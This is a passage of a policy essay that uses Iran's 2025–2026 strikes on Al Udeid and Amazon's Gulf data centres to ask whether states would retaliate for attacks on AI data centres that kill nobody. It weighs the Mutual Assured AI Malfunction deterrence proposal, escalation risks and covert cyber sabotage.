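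The next day Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East, and said it had matched the number of American bombs. Iran had warned Qatar beforehand, and the United States had already moved most of its people and aircraft. The attack killed nobody. Air defences stopped 13 of the missiles, and the other destroyed a dome that housed communications equipment.

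This comes close to the case of Norland's empty battery. Iran had reported no deaths at the three sites, yet its leaders responded with force that they could expect to kill few people or none. This suggests that they worried about how many people they would kill, or compared that number with Iran's own deaths. The inference would be stronger if the American strikes had been isolated, but Israel had been killing Iranians all week, and Tehran saw Israel and the United States as partners.

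Trump called the attack "very weak" and thanked Iran for giving early notice, which he said had prevented deaths and injuries. He did not retaliate, and within hours he announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran. Few leaders have said so openly that an attack on their forces did not matter much because nobody was hurt. But Trump also believed the bombs had destroyed the nuclear sites, so he had little to gain from further strikes. Qatar condemned the attack on its territory and said it had the right to respond, but it took no military action.

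Iran's other response, also non-military, was to suspend cooperation in early July with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had been monitoring its nuclear sites.

### Amazon's data centres, March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by attacking Gulf states that hosted American forces, among other targets. On 1 March its drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory firm, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

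Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck one of the sites, "creating sparks and fire", according to a notice quoted by 404 Media. The company confirmed the drone strikes late the following day. They had damaged buildings and cut off power, and firefighting had caused water damage.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, customers who run their work in several zones can carry on. But the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. The strikes disrupted roughly 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and the ride-hailing company Careem were among the businesses that reported problems. Small Wars Journal reports that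 the disruption to banking, payments and ride-hailing lasted more than 24 hours. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, noted that the disruption was limited to the region, whereas some earlier AWS software failures had caused outages around the world.

The damage lasted much longer than this suggested. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that at the end of April, Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several more months and its status page listed 37 services there as disrupted. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that on 15 September the company admitted it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them, but those without backups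 lost their records permanently.

Amazon did not say whether the strikes had injured any employees, according to The Record. News coverage of the three sites mentions no deaths, and Amazon would have struggled to conceal one for nine months, so probably no one died.

Accounts differ on what time of day the strikes happened, which could have affected how many people were at risk. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts them before sunrise. But Amazon's notice put the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. If the notice is right, the drones arrived on a Sunday afternoon, during the Emirati weekend. Data centres need few staff for their size, so an attack can wreck one without killing anyone even on a working day.

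### Iran's reasons

Iran's Fars news agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The choice of Bahrain is odd because, by Amazon's account, it was the one place where the drone only landed nearby. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* reports both accounts. Tom's Hardware reports a plainer version of Iran's claim, that AWS hosted American military work in Bahrain. Amazon declined to comment.

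Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the US military uses AWS for some of its computing, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for certain intelligence tasks. But Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that classified work stays at sites in the United States, although the strikes might have affected contractors' data. RUSI thinks Iran very probably targeted the UAE sites but is highly unlikely to have known whether they held military data.

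RUSI suggests other motives. The strikes damaged the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place for American technology companies to invest, and they made ordinary people feel the war when their banking apps stopped working. Neither aim required Iran to kill anyone. If RUSI is right, attackers may choose data centres partly because striking them can do so much harm without bloodshed.

Under the laws of war, an attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with its military benefit. This proportionality rule is separate from the one on self-defence. RUSI argues that outages and lost data can count as civilian harm even when the strike kills or injures no civilians. It adds that a data centre used by both soldiers and civilians can be a lawful target, but that an attacker cannot reliably find out how much military work it handles.

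### How the UAE, Bahrain, the United States and Amazon responded

The UAE closed its embassy in Tehran and withdrew its ambassador on the day of the strikes. In its statement, *UAE Announces Closure of Embassy in Tehran and Withdrawal of Ambassador* (2026), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs condemned missile attacks on residential areas, airports, ports and service facilities, but did not mention data centres.

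The UAE also used force, but secretly. JNS relays a Wall Street Journal report that the UAE carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran, beginning in the first days of the war. Some hit Iranian energy facilities in response to attacks on Emirati oil and gas sites. The targets included a refinery on Lavan Island. An earlier Wall Street Journal story had described the refinery attack, and L'Orient Today's *UAE attacked Iran last month, WSJ reports* (2026) noted that the news agency AFP could not verify it.

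If the reports are accurate, the UAE was willing to bomb Iran over damage to facilities, and it chose targets that matched its own losses, as Schelling recommended. The secrecy also fits Carson's argument, since Iran could ignore an attack that nobody had announced. But JNS does not link any of the strikes to the data centres.

On 11 March the UN Security Council adopted a resolution that Bahrain had drafted on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan. It condemned Iran's attacks on those countries, demanded that the attacks stop, and deplored the targeting of civilian objects and the civilian casualties, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2817* (2026). The Security Council's *Resolution 2817* (2026) cites a letter from Bahrain dated 28 February, the day before drones hit Amazon's data centres, so Bahrain's original complaint was not about that attack.

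The United States was already bombing Iran and announced no separate retaliation for the attack on an American company. In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding, a former US intelligence official, argued that Washington should adopt a clear policy of treating an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. She called for "decisive force" at the first test of this policy and did not make deaths a condition. Her proposal implies that companies could not count on such protection in March 2026.

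Amazon's options were all defensive. It advised customers to move their work to other regions and later suspended some billing in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). In September it said it was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and remained committed to Bahrain in the long term, but did not promise further news about Bahrain before early 2027.

### Later threats and attacks

Iran went on threatening American technology companies, and attacked Amazon again at least once.

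| Date (2026) | Event | Iran's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | A news outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards lists 29 sites of American technology companies as targets | Their links to Israel |
| 31 March | The Revolutionary Guards threaten 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia | The killing of senior Iranian officials |
| 1–2 April | A strike damages Amazon's operations in Bahrain; Iran also claims to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai | "The killing of Iranians" |
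| 3 April | An Iranian general threatens the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi | Trump's threat to bomb power and desalination plants |
| 21 July | Iran claims to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles | An American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin |

The April strike in Bahrain almost certainly happened. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, cites a Financial Times source who confirmed the damage. Bahrain's interior ministry had reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, without naming the company or mentioning casualties. Markovic writes that disruption to a second zone in April took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. The only evidence of a strike on the Oracle site was Iran's statement, reported in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*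 (2026).

The July attack is more doubtful. Neither Amazon nor the American or Bahraini authorities confirmed it, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain had already been offline for months, so the outage was not evidence of an attack. Iran may have chosen the target because nobody could check a claim to have destroyed it.

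Before the April strike, the Revolutionary Guards told employees of the 18 companies to leave their workplaces "to save their lives", according to Polskie Radio's *White House says U.S. military ready to counter Iran* (2026). Semafor's *Jittery tech firms boost security on Iran threats* (2026) reported that they gave the same advice to people living within a kilometre. Iran may have wanted to destroy buildings without killing the staff, as it apparently did at Al Udeid. But such a warning can also empty offices and frighten investors even if no drone is launched. An unnamed White House official replied that the US military was prepared to "curtail any attacks", but did not threaten any particular punishment if a company's building were hit.

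By contrast, an attack on an Iranian facility killed people. On 11 March a missile destroyed Bank Sepah's digital security centre in Tehran, which was processing salaries for the armed forces. State television reported that several employees had died, according to American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat* (2026). Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that the bank had been "bombed while full of employees" and promised retribution, according to Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets*. Two days later, a drone attack caused minor damage in Dubai's financial district, where American banks such as Goldman Sachs have offices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

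Araghchi's words suggest that the deaths mattered, but Iran's military command emphasised the kind of target. It called the strike an "illegitimate and uncommon action" that forced Iran to target economic centres and banks, an argument that would apply equally to an empty bank. Iran's threat over power plants and its claim about Darkhovin followed the same logic, in which an attack on one kind of facility justified an attack on another. The attack on Bank Sepah might therefore have led to threats against American banks even if it had killed nobody.

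### Why the Amazon case cannot isolate the effect of deaths

If one of the drones had killed five technicians in the UAE, the United States would still have been bombing Iran the next day, and the UAE would still have closed its embassy. Any extra American strikes would have been as hard to distinguish from the ongoing bombing as any retaliation for the Reapers lost in the same weeks.

It is also unclear which government should have retaliated. The company was American, but the buildings stood in the UAE and Bahrain, and many of the customers who lost service were local. The United States could see the strikes as attacks on its partners, as Trump had done after Abqaiq, while the Gulf governments could see them as a consequence of a war that Washington had started. If a data centre in Virginia were attacked, the United States would clearly be the one to retaliate, and its response might be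 much stronger even if the damage were the same and nobody died.

Iran also attacked targets other than the data centres. It fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the UAE during the war, according to JNS, and The Record lists airports, hotels and oil and gas sites among its targets in the region. Some of these attacks killed civilians. The UAE was therefore responding to a deadly campaign, so its air strikes do not refute a casualty threshold. The lack of a separate response to the strikes on Amazon does not support one either, since governments rarely announce a reprisal for each building they lose in a war.

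The Wall Street Journal's sources tied some of the Emirati air strikes to attacks on oil and gas sites, but apparently none to the attacks on data centres. Oil and gas fund much of the Emirati state, which owns most of the industry, whereas the data centres belonged to a foreign company whose customers could move their work abroad. The UAE may have cared more about who bore the loss than about how many people had died. Testing this would require the number of people Iran killed at the oil and gas sites, which JNS does not give.

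## Would the pattern hold for AI data centres?

No government has openly attacked a data centre to slow a rival's AI programme, and Iran seems to have had other aims when it struck Amazon's sites in 2026. But strategists have debated such attacks since March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the company Scale AI. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival AI project that threatens them.

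The credibility of a threat to sabotage a data centre depends on how the owner would respond. Sabotage would be fairly safe for the attacker if a government would respond mildly because nobody had died, but a rival might not dare to try it if that government would go to war.

### How MAIM is meant to work

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built it first might design weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The country might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would fear both outcomes and try to disable the project early. A government that expects this has less reason to race.

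The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power knows that a country it attacks could still destroy it in return. MAIM instead depends on striking first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The paper's clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human help.

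The possible actions form an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage against the rival's AI project.
2. Covert sabotage.
3. Overt cyberattacks.
4. Kinetic attacks on data centres.
5. Broader hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

(This ladder ranks what the attacker might do. The six-step scale ranks the victim's possible responses.)

Starting with less severe actions gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues regard kinetic attacks as "likely unnecessary", but others have discussed them more seriously. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, could affect competition between the United States and China. Stokes worked on national security under President Barack Obama. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider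 Military Strikes*, described the report as a call for the United States to start preparing drills.

At an online event in September 2026, Stokes discussed options for stopping China, from diplomacy to physical strikes on data centres. He acknowledged that such strikes could draw the United States and China into full-scale war, according to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site.

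### Building far from cities

MAIM's supporters want any attack to kill few people. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres in remote areas, which they call "city avoidance", a term borrowed from nuclear strategy. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. One is to put data centres far from important military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to cause escalation.

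Building AI data centres in remote places could reduce the risk of escalation in two ways. The owner might be less inclined to retaliate if fewer of its people died. The attacker might also be less reluctant to use a limited strike if it expected to kill fewer people, and so have less reason to wait until only a desperate, larger attack would work.

But the nuclear analogy also shows the limits of this policy. Distance from a city reduces deaths, but it does not make the target less important. The United States put many of its missile silos in thinly populated parts of Montana and North Dakota, and nobody concluded that Washington would respond mildly if the Soviet Union destroyed them.

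### The argument from precedent

The case for expecting restraint after an attack on a data centre is easier to assess as a list of premises:

1. States usually hold back from military retaliation when an attack kills none of their people.
2. An AI data centre is similar enough to the drones and facilities in past cases for the same pattern to apply.
3. A rival could destroy AI data centres without killing anyone.
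4. The owner's restraint would last through as many attacks as a useful delay requires.
5. Therefore, a state that lost AI data centres in this way would probably not retaliate with military force.

The claim that states usually hold back has decent support for single incidents outside a war. But the United States did respond with strikes in 1964 under Johnson and in 1988 under Reagan, and a later president could do the same. Most of the cases are also American, and the United States tends to lose its equipment abroad. None of the bloodless attacks in the comparison was a missile strike by one nuclear power on another's home territory, as an attack on an American or Chinese AI campus would probably be.

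### A drone and an AI campus

Data centres differ from drones in almost every way that might affect retaliation:

| | Surveillance drone | Large AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $4 million for an older MQ-1, $30 million for a Reaper, $200 million for a Global Hawk | $30 billion for the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi |
| Replacement time | Short if the fleet has a spare | Months or years; Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE six months after the 2026 strikes |
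| Location | Often abroad or over the sea | On the territory of the owner's state or a partner |
| People on site | None | Usually dozens to hundreds of staff, and sometimes thousands of builders during construction |
| Civilian dependence | Very little | Low for a site that only trains AI, high for one that also serves banks or hospitals |
| Strategic value | One source of intelligence among many | Possibly decisive, if MAIM's supporters are right about superintelligence |

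The Stargate campus costs as much as 150 Global Hawks. In Leal and Musgrave's survey, people wanted about as much retaliation for billions of dollars of economic damage as for several deaths. If governments react the same way, destroying one campus could provoke a response typical of a deadly attack, even if nobody was inside.

A whole country, though, might be able to bear the loss of one campus. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told a US House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that American data centres were reaching gigawatt scale, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips each. He said Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. The cost of the Stargate campus would equal less than 5 percent of that, and the four companies have since raised their planned spending. If the instrumental argument is right, the loss of one site should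 therefore provoke a much milder response than the loss of 20.

The United States would be less likely to show restraint if the data centre were on its own soil. A missile that hit one in Texas would violate American sovereignty, whatever it destroyed, and would give the United States a much stronger legal claim to self-defence than it had over the oil tankers in the Gulf. The government would also find it hard to disown the data centre in the way Russia disowned the drone in 2015.

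The most important difference between drones and AI data centres is their strategic value, which creates a problem for anyone who combines MAIM with the argument from precedent. A rival would risk bombing a data centre only if it thought the AI inside could decide the balance of power. If the owner thinks so too, it has lost something far more important than a drone. A government that considers a project key to its survival seems unlikely to let its destruction go unanswered.

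The two governments might disagree about the project's importance. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. A sceptical government that lost a data centre might think its rival had panicked over an ordinary business. It would probably be furious but have less reason to risk a nuclear war.

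The danger is greater if the owner believes it is losing a race. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could let a country attack a nuclear power without suffering devastating retaliation. If the United States destroyed China's main AI campuses while it was ahead, Chinese leaders might conclude that it was about to gain this advantage and that they had to act while their own weapons still worked. Attacking satellites that serve nuclear forces carries a similar danger.

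Militaries may also use data centres. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* describes how American military intelligence systems used commercial AI, including Anthropic's Claude, during the first wave of strikes on Iran in 2026. Delaney thinks a government may see an attack on AI infrastructure as more escalatory than the attacker intended, because that infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power.

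Governments could make this more likely by changing the legal status of AI companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the United States to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. The group's aim is better protection, but the designation would also make it harder for a president to dismiss an attack on a private data centre as the company's problem.

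### The chance that nobody dies

An attack on one data centre could plausibly kill nobody, but it is much harder to be confident that attacks on many would kill nobody. Suppose that 50 people are at a site during an attack and that each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of dying. The chance that all 50 survive is 0.999^50, or about 95 percent. If 30 such sites are attacked, 1,500 people are at risk, and the chance that all of them survive is 0.999^1500, or about 22 percent.

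| Each person's chance of dying | Chance of no deaths at one site | Chance of no deaths at 30 sites | Average deaths across 30 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 0.36 | Almost zero | 30 |

A small risk of killing someone grows quickly as an attacker hits more sites or more people are present, as some invented numbers illustrate. An attacker who was 95 percent sure of killing nobody at each site would probably kill someone if they attacked 30. If 2,000 builders were working at a single campus and each had a 0.1 percent chance of dying, the chance that they would all survive would be only about 14 percent.

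This calculation unrealistically assumes that deaths are independent, when people in the same building tend to live or die together. In the extreme case, everyone at a site either survives or dies. If each site has a 0.1 percent chance of everyone dying, the average number of deaths across 30 sites is still 1.5, but the chance that nobody dies anywhere rises from 0.22 to 0.97. In the other 3 percent of cases, at least 50 people die. Clustering therefore makes a campaign without deaths more likely, but makes the death toll much higher if anyone does die.

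Mistakes can also affect every site at once. An attacker who misunderstood when data centres change shifts would probably make the same error everywhere. Suppose the attacker thinks the risk to each person is the same at every site and is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 2 percent. The chance of no deaths is then about 0.66 at one site and 0.11 across 30 sites. After the first attacks in a campaign, many employees at other sites would presumably go home, while firefighters and repair crews would arrive at the damaged ones.

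How much this matters depends on which version of the casualty claim is correct. If there is a strict threshold of one death, the death of a single technician could change the response completely. If the effect grows with the number of deaths, one or two would add little to the shock of losing 30 data centres.

A crew effect would make restraint even less likely, because an occupied data centre resembles a crewed aircraft more than a drone. Its owner could reasonably say that the attacker had been willing to kill everyone inside.

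### Deaths from outages

An attack could also kill people far from the data centre. In June 2024 a ransomware attack disrupted blood testing in London, and King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Destroying a data centre could cause similar delays at a hospital that kept its only records there, or at an emergency service that relied on the centre to direct ambulances.

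The risk varies widely between sites. A campus that only trains new AI models could go offline without interrupting any hospital's work, although companies can use the same hardware to serve customers. The outages after the attack on Amazon's UAE sites mainly affected banking, payments and ride-hailing, which people can usually manage without for a day. Damage to the local electricity supply could be much deadlier. Texas attributed 246 deaths, most of them from hypothermia, to the winter storm that caused its power cuts in February 2021.

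Building a data centre in a remote place does little to protect people hundreds of miles away who depend on it. Separating AI training from other computing would help more. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney mention more specialised AI infrastructure as one possible way to support MAIM, though they doubt that MAIM would work overall.

Indirect deaths, such as those of hospital patients, may have less influence on retaliation than deaths at the site. They come to light slowly, and it is often unclear whether the patient would have died anyway. A government would probably choose its first response before it had a reliable count, much as Trump decided not to retaliate for the attack on Al-Asad before he knew how many soldiers had brain injuries. But deaths in hospitals could increase public support for retaliation over the following weeks, and they would give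 a government that already wanted to retaliate a much better justification than damage to a building alone.

### Dozens of targets

An attacker could not delay a major AI programme for years with one strike. According to estimates from a quantitative model of attacks on American and Chinese computing power, a useful delay would require destroying several dozen targets, some of which could contain many separate buildings. Even then, an attack in the last year before superintelligence would delay it by no more than about three years.

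This is partly because companies add more computing power each year than the year before, so they would soon replace much of what they had lost. A government could also seize the surviving hardware and give it to the leading AI company. In some versions of the model, this cancelled out most of the delay. The results depend on uncertain forecasts of AI progress and on the assumption that the victim keeps racing, but they suggest that an attacker could not rely on a single strike.

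Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, puts the number of targets even higher, in the hundreds. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit that many AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that the threat of such an attack is therefore not credible.

The need for so many attacks weakens the argument from precedent in two ways. Some of the targets in the model are chip factories, which generally run day and night with far more than 50 people, so the chance of killing nobody is probably much lower than in the worked example. Dozens of missile strikes on a country's territory would also look like the start of a war, so Pearl Harbor might be the most relevant precedent, rather than the Global Hawk. Even in the Gulf of Tonkin, Johnson responded to the first attack with a protest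 but ordered air strikes after a second was reported.

An attacker therefore faces a trade-off. A strike on one remote data centre could well kill nobody and might bring a mild response, but it would cause little delay. An attack large enough to cause years of delay would be much more likely to kill people, and much more likely to look like war even if nobody died.

In defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping superintelligence, because it shows the rival how seriously other states take the danger and how much further they might go. On this view, a single attack can serve as a warning, so the example's 0.95 chance of killing nobody is more relevant than the 0.22.

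*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to dangerous AI development, explains why this may not be enough. A state may expect superintelligence to bring permanent security or world dominance, and a few months' delay would be a minor setback by comparison. To deter that state, a rival might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation and make the death toll at the data centre almost irrelevant.

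### Critics who expect fierce retaliation

Several critics of MAIM expect the victim to hit back hard, and none of them makes this conditional on deaths. Delaney writes that China could reasonably expect "fierce retaliation" for kinetic strikes on American soil, especially if the United States had publicly promised it. Wildeford and Delaney take the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review to mean that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think a missile strike on a data centre would probably be even riskier for China.

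Reaction to Stokes's comments suggests that some Chinese writers would also want a severe response. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He proposed retaliating against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and possibly against the American mainland. In Washington, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it reckless to risk war between nuclear powers because a data centre might be used for AGI. 蕃新聞 reported both reactions.

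Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, and he said openly that he wanted to deter an attack by convincing Americans that it would do them great harm. People who make threats for this purpose have a reason to exaggerate. Trump, for example, never carried out his January 2020 threat to strike 52 Iranian sites. The 2018 review was also meant to deter. These sources show that people in both countries can imagine a war over a data centre, but not that either government would start one.

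A related criticism is that MAIM would make both sides nervous before any attack took place. Mazarr quotes a warning from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), an early assessment of the proposal, that each side would watch the other's AI work with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Leaders who lost one data centre might then retaliate before they knew how many people had died, because they could easily take the strike for the first of many.

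In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who both work at MIRI, rate the risk of war as high if states hold back AI by threatening sabotage. They also rate it as high if the US government races to build superintelligence, and as medium if governments mostly leave AI companies alone. They list whether sabotage would prompt further escalation as an open research question.

### The reply from MAIM's defenders

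Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing to build superintelligence. With or without a theory like MAIM, they say, states will be tempted to attack a rival that seems close to overwhelming power. Discussing a ladder of responses in advance would at least make the attacks more predictable. Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that a victim would take an attack calmly because few people had died.

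They also expect opinions about what is legitimate to change. Few people in 1930 could have imagined mutual assured destruction, and governments may similarly come to see an attempt at superintelligence as the real act of aggression, and sabotage as self-defence. If its own allies agreed, the sabotaged country might find retaliation harder to justify.

The pattern could hold, but the victim would have to accept that its own project had provoked the attack. Governments rarely accept this. Russia did not when Turkey shot down one of its jets in 2015, although Turkey had warned for weeks that it would fire on intruding aircraft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM can work without escalation only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be "someone who doesn't get the word". But it agrees with Hendrycks and Khoja that a race for AGI would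 also increase the risk of escalation.

Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, and a 60 percent chance that it will then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will accurately describe events.

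He expects the United States to back down because he thinks most Americans would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and because China might agree to limit its own AI work in return. He does not cite a low death toll as a reason. Russia's reasons for not attacking Turkey were similar, and they also had little to do with the number of deaths. Building data centres in remote places could make it easier for an American president to accept such a deal, since voters would not be mourning anyone, but fear of war would be the main cause of restraint.

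### Whether expected restraint invites attack

If rivals expect a mild response to attacks on empty data centres, they may attack more of them. This is Lin-Greenberg's "amplified aggression" applied to buildings. Building data centres in remote places could therefore make each incident less dangerous but incidents more common, so the overall risk of war could rise or fall.

A government that moves its data centres away from people weakens deterrence, because an attacker can then destroy them without causing hundreds of civilian deaths, which would make retaliation more likely.

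Building in a city for this reason would be using residents as human shields. The laws of war require governments to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military targets in or near densely populated areas. It also might not work, because a state that thought its survival was at stake might accept the civilian deaths. MAIM's supporters would also say that easier sabotage is part of the purpose, because they want every large AI project to remain vulnerable so that no government feels safe enough to race.

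Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make an attack less rewarding by building an AI sector that could survive one and keep operating. If the loss of any single site mattered little, a rival would have less reason to destroy it, and the owner would have less reason to retaliate. Mazarr would combine this kind of resilience with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

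A country that makes its data centres more resilient by dispersing, hiding and defending them may look as though it is preparing for an AI race. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

### Promising to retaliate

A government could try to deter attacks on its data centres by promising to retaliate even if no one died. Delaney lists a credible commitment to severe retaliation among the policies for people who would rather the United States race than rely on MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe a version that combines a promise of massive retaliation with well-protected data centres and secrecy about their progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. Emily Harding's proposal to treat attacks on critical American companies as attacks on the United States has a similar purpose.

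Such a promise would cover attacks on equipment, which Pompeo's 2019 warning left out, and would probably make at least some rivals more cautious.

A promise to retaliate is dangerous if the rival attacks anyway. Suppose Norland's president has promised to bomb anyone who destroys a Norlandic data centre. Sudland destroys one at night, kills nobody and immediately offers to negotiate. The president must then either kill Sudlanders over a building, which may start a war, or break her word, after which Sudland and everyone else will doubt her next promise. Without the promise, she could have imposed sanctions and taken the offer seriously.

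Kennedy had more freedom in October 1962. His advisers had agreed in private to bomb the missile site, so he could wait without publicly going back on his word. Trump did not carry out a public threat in January 2020 and suffered little visible harm, which suggests that leaders can sometimes back down even after a public threat. However, a threat that a leader can easily abandon is also less likely to deter anyone.

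A vaguer warning might avoid some of these problems. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have suggested they could use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without giving an exact threshold. They treat the fact that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid as evidence that ambiguity can deter, but this evidence is weak because rivals may never have wanted to do so in peacetime. Still, a government that promised only "serious consequences" could choose a cyberattack, sanctions or air strikes once it knew what had happened and how many people had died.

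Mazarr also wants the United States to keep a wide range of ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike. This requires the ability to respond, but not a promise to use a particular weapon. It seems safer for attacks that kill nobody, because the appropriate response is so hard to know in advance.

### Covert cyber sabotage

Cyber sabotage can damage an AI project without physically endangering anyone on site, and the owner may not realise it has been attacked. Delaney regards cyberattacks as already normal between rivals, but considers missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects far outside accepted behaviour.

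The precedents for cyberattacks also suggest more restraint. Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with physical force, and in the survey of Americans, Britons and Israelis, only cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation. The loss may be modest too, since MIRI points out that a company whose training run was sabotaged could return to a version saved before the damage.

MIRI reports that, in tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. This tended to settle into a stable pattern in which both kept making progress, but more slowly. There were few exercises, and the participants, like Lin-Greenberg's players, had nothing at stake. But the result fits Carson's argument about secrecy.

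In these cases, secrecy rather than a casualty threshold may explain the lack of retaliation. A government that mistakes sabotage for faulty hardware will not retaliate, and one that cannot prove who did it may hesitate. If the attack and convincing evidence of who was responsible later became public, the pressure to respond could rise sharply even though nobody had died.

Secrecy also makes sabotage less useful as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked it, because the expectation of failure is enough to discourage a race. That makes sense if the victim knows its project is being sabotaged. A company that blames its failures on a bad batch of chips will order new ones. A government that suspects sabotage may also blame the wrong country, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could make this more likely by imitating another state's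 methods.

For people who favour MAIM, Delaney suggests that AI companies should not adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what the companies were doing and disrupt it with cyberattacks, which would make them less likely to resort to missiles. Like building data centres in the desert, limiting cybersecurity has the drawback of making attacks easier. It might also help criminals or terrorists steal dangerous AI models.

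If companies did block covert sabotage, a rival that had relied on it would have to give up or use something more destructive. The owner's earlier patience would be a poor guide to its response. It might have tolerated years of failed training runs because it could repair the damage quietly, but it could not treat a missile strike the same way. It might also see the strike as the latest attack in a long campaign and retaliate for the whole campaign.
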